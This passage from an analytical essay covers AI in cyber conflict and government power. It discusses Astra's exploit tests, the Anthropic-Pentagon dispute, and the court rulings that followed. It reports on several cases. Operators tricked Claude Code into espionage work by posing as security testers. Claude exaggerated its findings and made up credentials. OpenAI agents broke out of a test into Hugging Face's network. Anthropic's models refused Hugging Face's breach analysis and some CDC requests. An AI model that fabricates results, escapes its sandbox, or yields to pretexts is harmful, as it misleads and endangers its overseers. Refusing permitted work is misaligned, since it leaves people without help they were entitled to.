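OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them to run commands on the computer of anyone who opened a particular file. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. In a separate test on 20 recently disclosed flaws, it found and used two others that nobody had known about.

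These targets were much harder than AISI's simulated company, though a browser in a laboratory still has no security team watching it. OpenAI also ran the assessment itself. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at Georgia Tech, warns in Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* that AI companies' judgements of their own models are necessarily biased. The bias could go either way. A company may like to advertise its model's power, but OpenAI also had a reason to avoid the rating, because it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over this risk.

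### A spying campaign run mostly by AI

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented case of a state using AI agents to break into networks. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators got Claude to help by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. They chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and banned the accounts.

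If people did only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations, which is the kind of gain Sulmeyer expects. But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work. The operators had to check everything, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic's estimate includes all the time this took.

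There are other reasons to doubt the estimate. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it may have missed human work done elsewhere. Its report doesn't name the victims or publish technical traces that other security companies could check. The group also relied overwhelmingly on freely available hacking tools, which suggests that AI gave the group speed and labour more than new techniques.

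Even so, a state agency thought the method was worth using with models much weaker than today's. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later that month, could complete tasks of only 16 minutes at 80% reliability.

### Why attackers may gain first

An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to protect every way in. AI may also speed up the attacker's work more than the defender's. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a consultation of experts by the American scientific advisory body, predicts that attackers will have the advantage in the near term for this reason. One team can find a flaw and write an exploit, but before a hospital installs a patch, it may have to test it with a dozen other programs and find a time when nobody needs the machines.

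AI can leave defenders exposed for longer even if it makes both sides faster. Suppose attackers used to take 20 days to exploit a newly announced flaw and a hospital took 30 days to install the patch, so the hospital was at risk for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the hospital's to 25, the hospital is at risk for 24 days.

Some old systems can't be patched, perhaps because the company that made the software has closed. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) expects attackers to concentrate on old software if defenders can find its flaws but can't reliably fix them. AI could still help by checking incoming data for attacks and blocking them before they reach the old software.

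AI also makes it worthwhile to attack organisations that attackers used to ignore. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that many organisations spend little on security because they assume attackers have too little to gain from them. If breaking into a small water company takes $20,000 of an expert's time, a foreign intelligence service will probably leave it alone. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the service could break into hundreds of them and keep the access for use in a crisis.

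### Why defenders may gain more later

A software developer can search its own code for flaws before anyone else sees it. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND study of four competitions predicts that this will help defenders in the long run, because AI could remove most flaws before release. Microsoft made a similar effort in the early 2000s, when it stopped 8,500 employees from working on new Windows features and spent two months retraining its staff to write secure software. Lawfare credits changes like these with making computer systems less vulnerable overall. AI could make such efforts much cheaper, and each repair protects every customer who installs it.

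Developers may benefit little from removing flaws until almost none are left, though. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 20% chance of finding any particular one. If the developer removes 90 of them, the attacker still has an 89% chance of finding at least one of the remaining ten. If the developer removes 99, the chance falls to 20%. These figures assume that the developer and the attacker search independently. If both use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a developer who searches first could remove most of what the attacker would have found.

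Maschmeyer argues that AI helps defenders more because it is good at noticing the unusual patterns in large amounts of data that reveal intruders, but bad at the creativity and deception that difficult attacks require. He cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took 17,600 actions in four days, and Hugging Face detected them almost immediately with its own AI agents. Maschmeyer therefore expects AI to help least with state operations, which depend most on staying hidden.

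This is only one case, and the agents did get in. An intelligence service could also tell its agents to work slowly and quietly. Maschmeyer replies that this kind of human guidance loses the speed that made automation attractive. But a state could have agents work slowly in 1,000 networks at once and still collect far more intelligence than it does today.

Maschmeyer and Sulmeyer disagree mainly about what holds states back. One possible obstacle is a shortage of skilled people, which AI already partly relieves. Another is the difficulty of deceiving a competent defender for months. The public tests provide very little evidence on whether AI helps with this, because their networks have no defenders.

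The RAND study warns that an enemy who took over the AI system monitoring a defender's network could gain access to the whole network. Attackers' AI agents are vulnerable too, and Maschmeyer wants defenders to plant false information and traps that would mislead the agents or waste their computing power.

### How long restricted access keeps a lead

AI companies try to give defenders a head start by limiting who can use their most capable models. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview and set up Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a testing alliance with rival AI laboratories and other companies. OpenAI released Astra widely on 3 September but planned to open its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges organisations to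 patch the important flaws such models reveal and says businesses should strengthen their defences within a few months.

The American government may get access even sooner. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to share certain new models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before they give other partners access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order is meant to help agencies assess risks and also sets up a clearinghouse for AI and cyber security. But an agency could also use its early access to search a rival's software for flaws. Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, already classes Mythos among "cyber weapons". A state that breaks into a rival's network during a short lead may keep its access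 after the lead ends, which is the lasting advantage Danzig describes.

Other states can soon download something similar. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open models, whose weights anyone can download, four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. The table shows how two Chinese models compared with older Claude models. The last column gives the estimated cost of one attempt at the 32-step attack, which was about $85 for both Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

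| Open model | On short tasks | On the 32-step attack | Cost of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

If task lengths double every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months gives closed models a useful but short lead, letting them handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as open models can. With the same lag, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its results don't predict this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back or stop users from removing the safeguards.

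A state can also use deception to get help from a closed model, as the group in Anthropic's report did. Safeguards against this are improving. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors for misuse. But safeguards can also block defenders. Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July break-in, so the company had to use Chinese open models instead.

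The United States therefore probably has a lead of some months, which is most valuable for spying and for repairing its own software. Countries that depend on old systems and have few security experts may lose the most. They can download attack tools as easily as anyone else, but they don't have the staff to patch the software in every hospital and power station. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that even publicly available models let people with no real cyber knowledge carry out complex attack tasks, so these countries will have to worry about criminals and small states as well as great powers.

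The public tests don't involve submarines or isolated military networks, so none of this shows that AI could disarm a nuclear power. Reading critics' messages is a much easier job for a government, because a small newspaper or opposition party may have only one part-time technician. AI could let the security services break into hundreds of such organisations with the staff they now need for a few.

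## Who can refuse or restrain a state that uses AI?

When security services can do more with the same staff, they need fewer people to agree to what they do. In Petrograd and Seoul, soldiers held the government back. If machines take over the soldiers' work, refusal would have to come from others, such as the companies that supply the AI, their employees, courts, legislatures or allied governments. The best evidence on whether they can restrain a state is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic kept its terms and lost the Pentagon as a customer, but the Pentagon continued to use AI in war throughout the dispute.

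### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

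The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

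Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the 1950 Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave those that relied on them six months to switch. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. When the United States went to war with Iran a day later, Claude was running in Maven.

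Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, who had negotiated for the Pentagon, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that the president and Congress should decide how the state uses AI, because voters elected them and not Anthropic's executives. On this view, a company that rules out a lawful use of a weapon or an intelligence tool is making national policy without answering to voters. Many people would sympathise with Anthropic's two limits, but another supplier might refuse to help defend an ally it disliked.

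Someone also has to decide what the limits cover. Some warships have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. If a contract bans fully autonomous weapons, officers need to know before the missiles arrive whether the ban covers such a gun. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but objects to a company supplying a critical system while reserving control over its lawful military uses.

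The Pentagon also feared that Claude would refuse to work during an operation. Claude had already refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the commercial version. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Testing reveals many such refusals, but it may miss one that would matter during an attack on a base.

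Relying on one supplier makes all this more dangerous. Until May 2026, Anthropic was the only company whose frontier models could run on the Pentagon's most secret networks. An army that bought all its shells from one supplier would also worry about depending on it, even if they got on well. People who fear AI-enabled coups also have some reason to sympathize with the Pentagon, because an executive who could switch off or redirect an army's AI would have power over the state.

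### Anthropic's case

Anthropic agreed that the government makes military decisions, but argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that the company knew how its models failed. A supplier can warn about such limits without trying to command the military, just as an aircraft maker can warn that a wing will break above a certain speed. Amodei also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was never written to address, so limiting the government to "lawful" uses would still permit too much. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

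The evidence about control favours Anthropic. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company can't change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The Pentagon conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings people can't fully inspect. This addresses the concern that Anthropic could sabotage the model during a war, but not the concern that Anthropic trained it to refuse some requests before delivering it.

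It also means that the two limits existed only in the contract. If an agency had used Claude to search through millions of Americans' records, Anthropic might never have found out. A soldier who refuses to fire keeps at least one gun from being used, but Anthropic could at most have complained afterwards about a breach of contract.

Anthropic's argument about surveillance has a weakness too. If the law is out of date, the democratic remedy is to change it, and one company's terms don't bind its competitors. But that doesn't justify punishing the company, because the Pentagon could have bought a different model.

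### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
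| Result | Label struck down, 27 August 2026 | Label upheld, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She doubted that officials really saw the company as a saboteur, because Hegseth had considered declaring it essential to national security days earlier. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

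The appeals court held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude under the second law when it trains the model not to do certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this reading depends on what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

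Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that no company can promise to develop AI safely if it can be given the label for any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

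Going into December, the Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the California ruling blocked the wider ban. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader restrictions than the two in the court record.

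Both courts decided only how the government may treat a supplier that objects, not whether the military may let AI choose targets or watch the whole population. The appeals court had also refused in April to suspend the label while it considered the case. It was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges are likely to defer most during a war, when a government also has the most reason to ignore limits.

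### How much bargaining power companies have

Anthropic was in an unusually strong position in February 2026 because it was the only supplier on the Pentagon's most secret networks, but its refusal didn't stop any known operation. The Pentagon kept using Claude in Iran and cleared eight companies for those networks in May. By September, about seven months after the refusal, it was ready to move the last of its classified work to other models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

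Refusing the Pentagon didn't ruin Anthropic. The company raised about $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. The ban on contractors was a much greater threat, because many large companies do some work for the military and would have had to drop Claude altogether. A start-up that sells mainly to the Pentagon could not have afforded to refuse, and even Anthropic needed a court to protect its other business.

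OpenAI accepted Pentagon contracts and says it kept its own limits. The contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As written, these limits are stricter than those Anthropic asked for.

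One possible explanation is the wording. A ban on directing autonomous weapons does little if it applies only where the law or Pentagon policy already requires human control, because the Pentagon can change its policy. A ban that applies regardless would be much stronger. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", but he had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI. The other explanation, from Judge Lin, is that the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic's public criticism than to its limits. Outsiders can't tell which is right without seeing the full contracts.

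In 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and its Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil. Hegseth's order to include an "any lawful use" clause also covers Google's contracts.

Forethought recommends having several AI suppliers as a safeguard against coups, but this also makes it easier for a government to get around a company that refuses. Suppose each company has an 80% chance of refusing to supply AI for a particular abuse. With one supplier, the government has a 20% chance of getting what it wants. With eight suppliers that decide independently, the chance rises to 83%, because only one needs to agree.

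Even if all eight refused, the government could download an open model, which on cyber tasks would be only a few months behind the best closed ones. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms on its own, as Forethought noted, but it can find another supplier with different terms. Companies can therefore delay a determined government by some months and make the dispute public, but they probably can't stop it.

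Employees face the same problem. In 2018, thousands of Google staff protested against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. Other companies took over, and Maven became the system that American forces used in Iran. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, but their employers kept working with the Pentagon. Skilled engineers still have some influence over their own company because they are hard to replace, but they will have less if AI takes over their work.

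### The June 2026 memorandum

Trump made the Pentagon's position the policy of all national security agencies on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires them to make sure no company can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, prevent its use, or significantly change it without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. They must also make it quicker to buy the best models from several vendors.

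The memorandum doesn't clearly forbid terms of use like OpenAI's. A company that can only complain about a breach can't switch anything off. OpenAI published its limits a month after Trump signed the memorandum, so the government evidently tolerated some limits. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads the contract clause as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit government use, and a cautious supplier might drop its limits.

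The memorandum also bans unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor free speech, and makes commanders responsible for respecting civil liberties. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls this "lip service". These promises are fragile because a later president could replace Trump's memorandum as easily as he replaced the Biden administration's, and because it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

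### How Chinese companies compare

Chinese companies are much less able to refuse the state. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and many large firms have internal Communist Party committees. In November 2020, regulators halted the share listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised the regulators in a speech. By contrast, Anthropic listed its shares less than nine months after the US president denounced it and ordered agencies to stop using its products.

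Chinese companies sometimes turn down military customers abroad. The drone maker DJI suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in 2022 because it didn't want its products used in combat, though both armies kept getting them through resellers. Refusing the Chinese army would be much riskier. A company that wanted to resist Beijing would be more likely to do it quietly, by sending its second-best engineers or handing over data slowly. Some companies have a motive to resist, since open ties to the army can bring American sanctions. Outsiders would hardly notice such resistance, so the absence of public disputes doesn't prove that cooperation is smooth.

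The American government has moved some way towards treating AI companies as instruments of the state. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the June memorandum as an attempt to redefine the government's relationship with frontier AI companies. Using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic would have gone further, because the company could not then have withdrawn. The United States still differs greatly from China. Anthropic refused in public, sued its own government, won one of its two cases and kept its other customers.

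### What laws and allies can do

If the Pentagon may do anything lawful with AI, legislators can restrict it by changing the law. A statute against the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons would apply to all eight suppliers and to any model the government built itself. It would also meet the Pentagon's main objection, since elected legislators would have written it. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

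The main current American rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon directive 3000.09. It doesn't ban them, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, and it requires senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before use. The Pentagon wrote the directive and can change it. The June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update it, and Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) suggests the change could be radical.

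The European Union's AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service can therefore use the same software without being bound by the Act, although national law and human rights law still apply.

No treaty in force bans autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for more talks on them, and three, including Russia, voted against. The UN secretary-general had asked for a binding treaty by 2026. But the main negotiations work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. A ban would also be hard to verify, because a drone that needs a pilot and one that doesn't may differ only in their software.

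Allies can withhold access to their territory and airfields, which software doesn't replace. In 2003, Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory. The United States invaded anyway, without the northern front it had planned. An ally that closes its airfields can still make a war slower and more expensive, but it may hesitate to refuse access if its army and hospitals run on American AI models that Washington could cut off.

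### Safeguards inside the systems

The closest replacement for a soldier who refuses an illegal order is a model that does the same. The appeals court's ruling makes this riskier for suppliers because it counts training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulating it. A company that added such a refusal without the Pentagon's approval could receive the label even if its intentions were good. But the June memorandum also requires AI to operate lawfully, so the Pentagon could order these refusals itself and test them before accepting a model.

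The legality of an order often depends on facts the model doesn't have. At Minab, the database described a school as part of a military compound, and a law-abiding model that relied on the database would not have objected. A model can also refuse lawful orders by mistake. If it wrongly refused 1% of 1,000 lawful targets a day, it would block ten valid strikes daily. Commanders would demand a way to overrule it, and if the commander who gave the order could always do so, the model's refusal would serve only as a warning.

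A military lawyer outside that commander's control could be required to approve each override, and the system could record who approved it and why. The version of Claude built for government already records a risk score for each request, though Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything. If a congressional committee or an independent inspector could read such records, they would have evidence of abuse even if no official leaked it. This kind of oversight would work slowly, and only where the legislature was willing to act on the evidence.

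These restraints also depend on who can change the model. Anyone with the weights and enough skill can train the refusals out, and a government that runs its own copy may be able to do so without the supplier's knowledge. Forethought's rule for companies, that several people must review every change, could apply to armies too. The reviewers could come from separate public institutions, and official inspectors could check that the army is using the approved version. Generals would probably accept this more readily than a company's veto, because everyone who could say no would be a public official.
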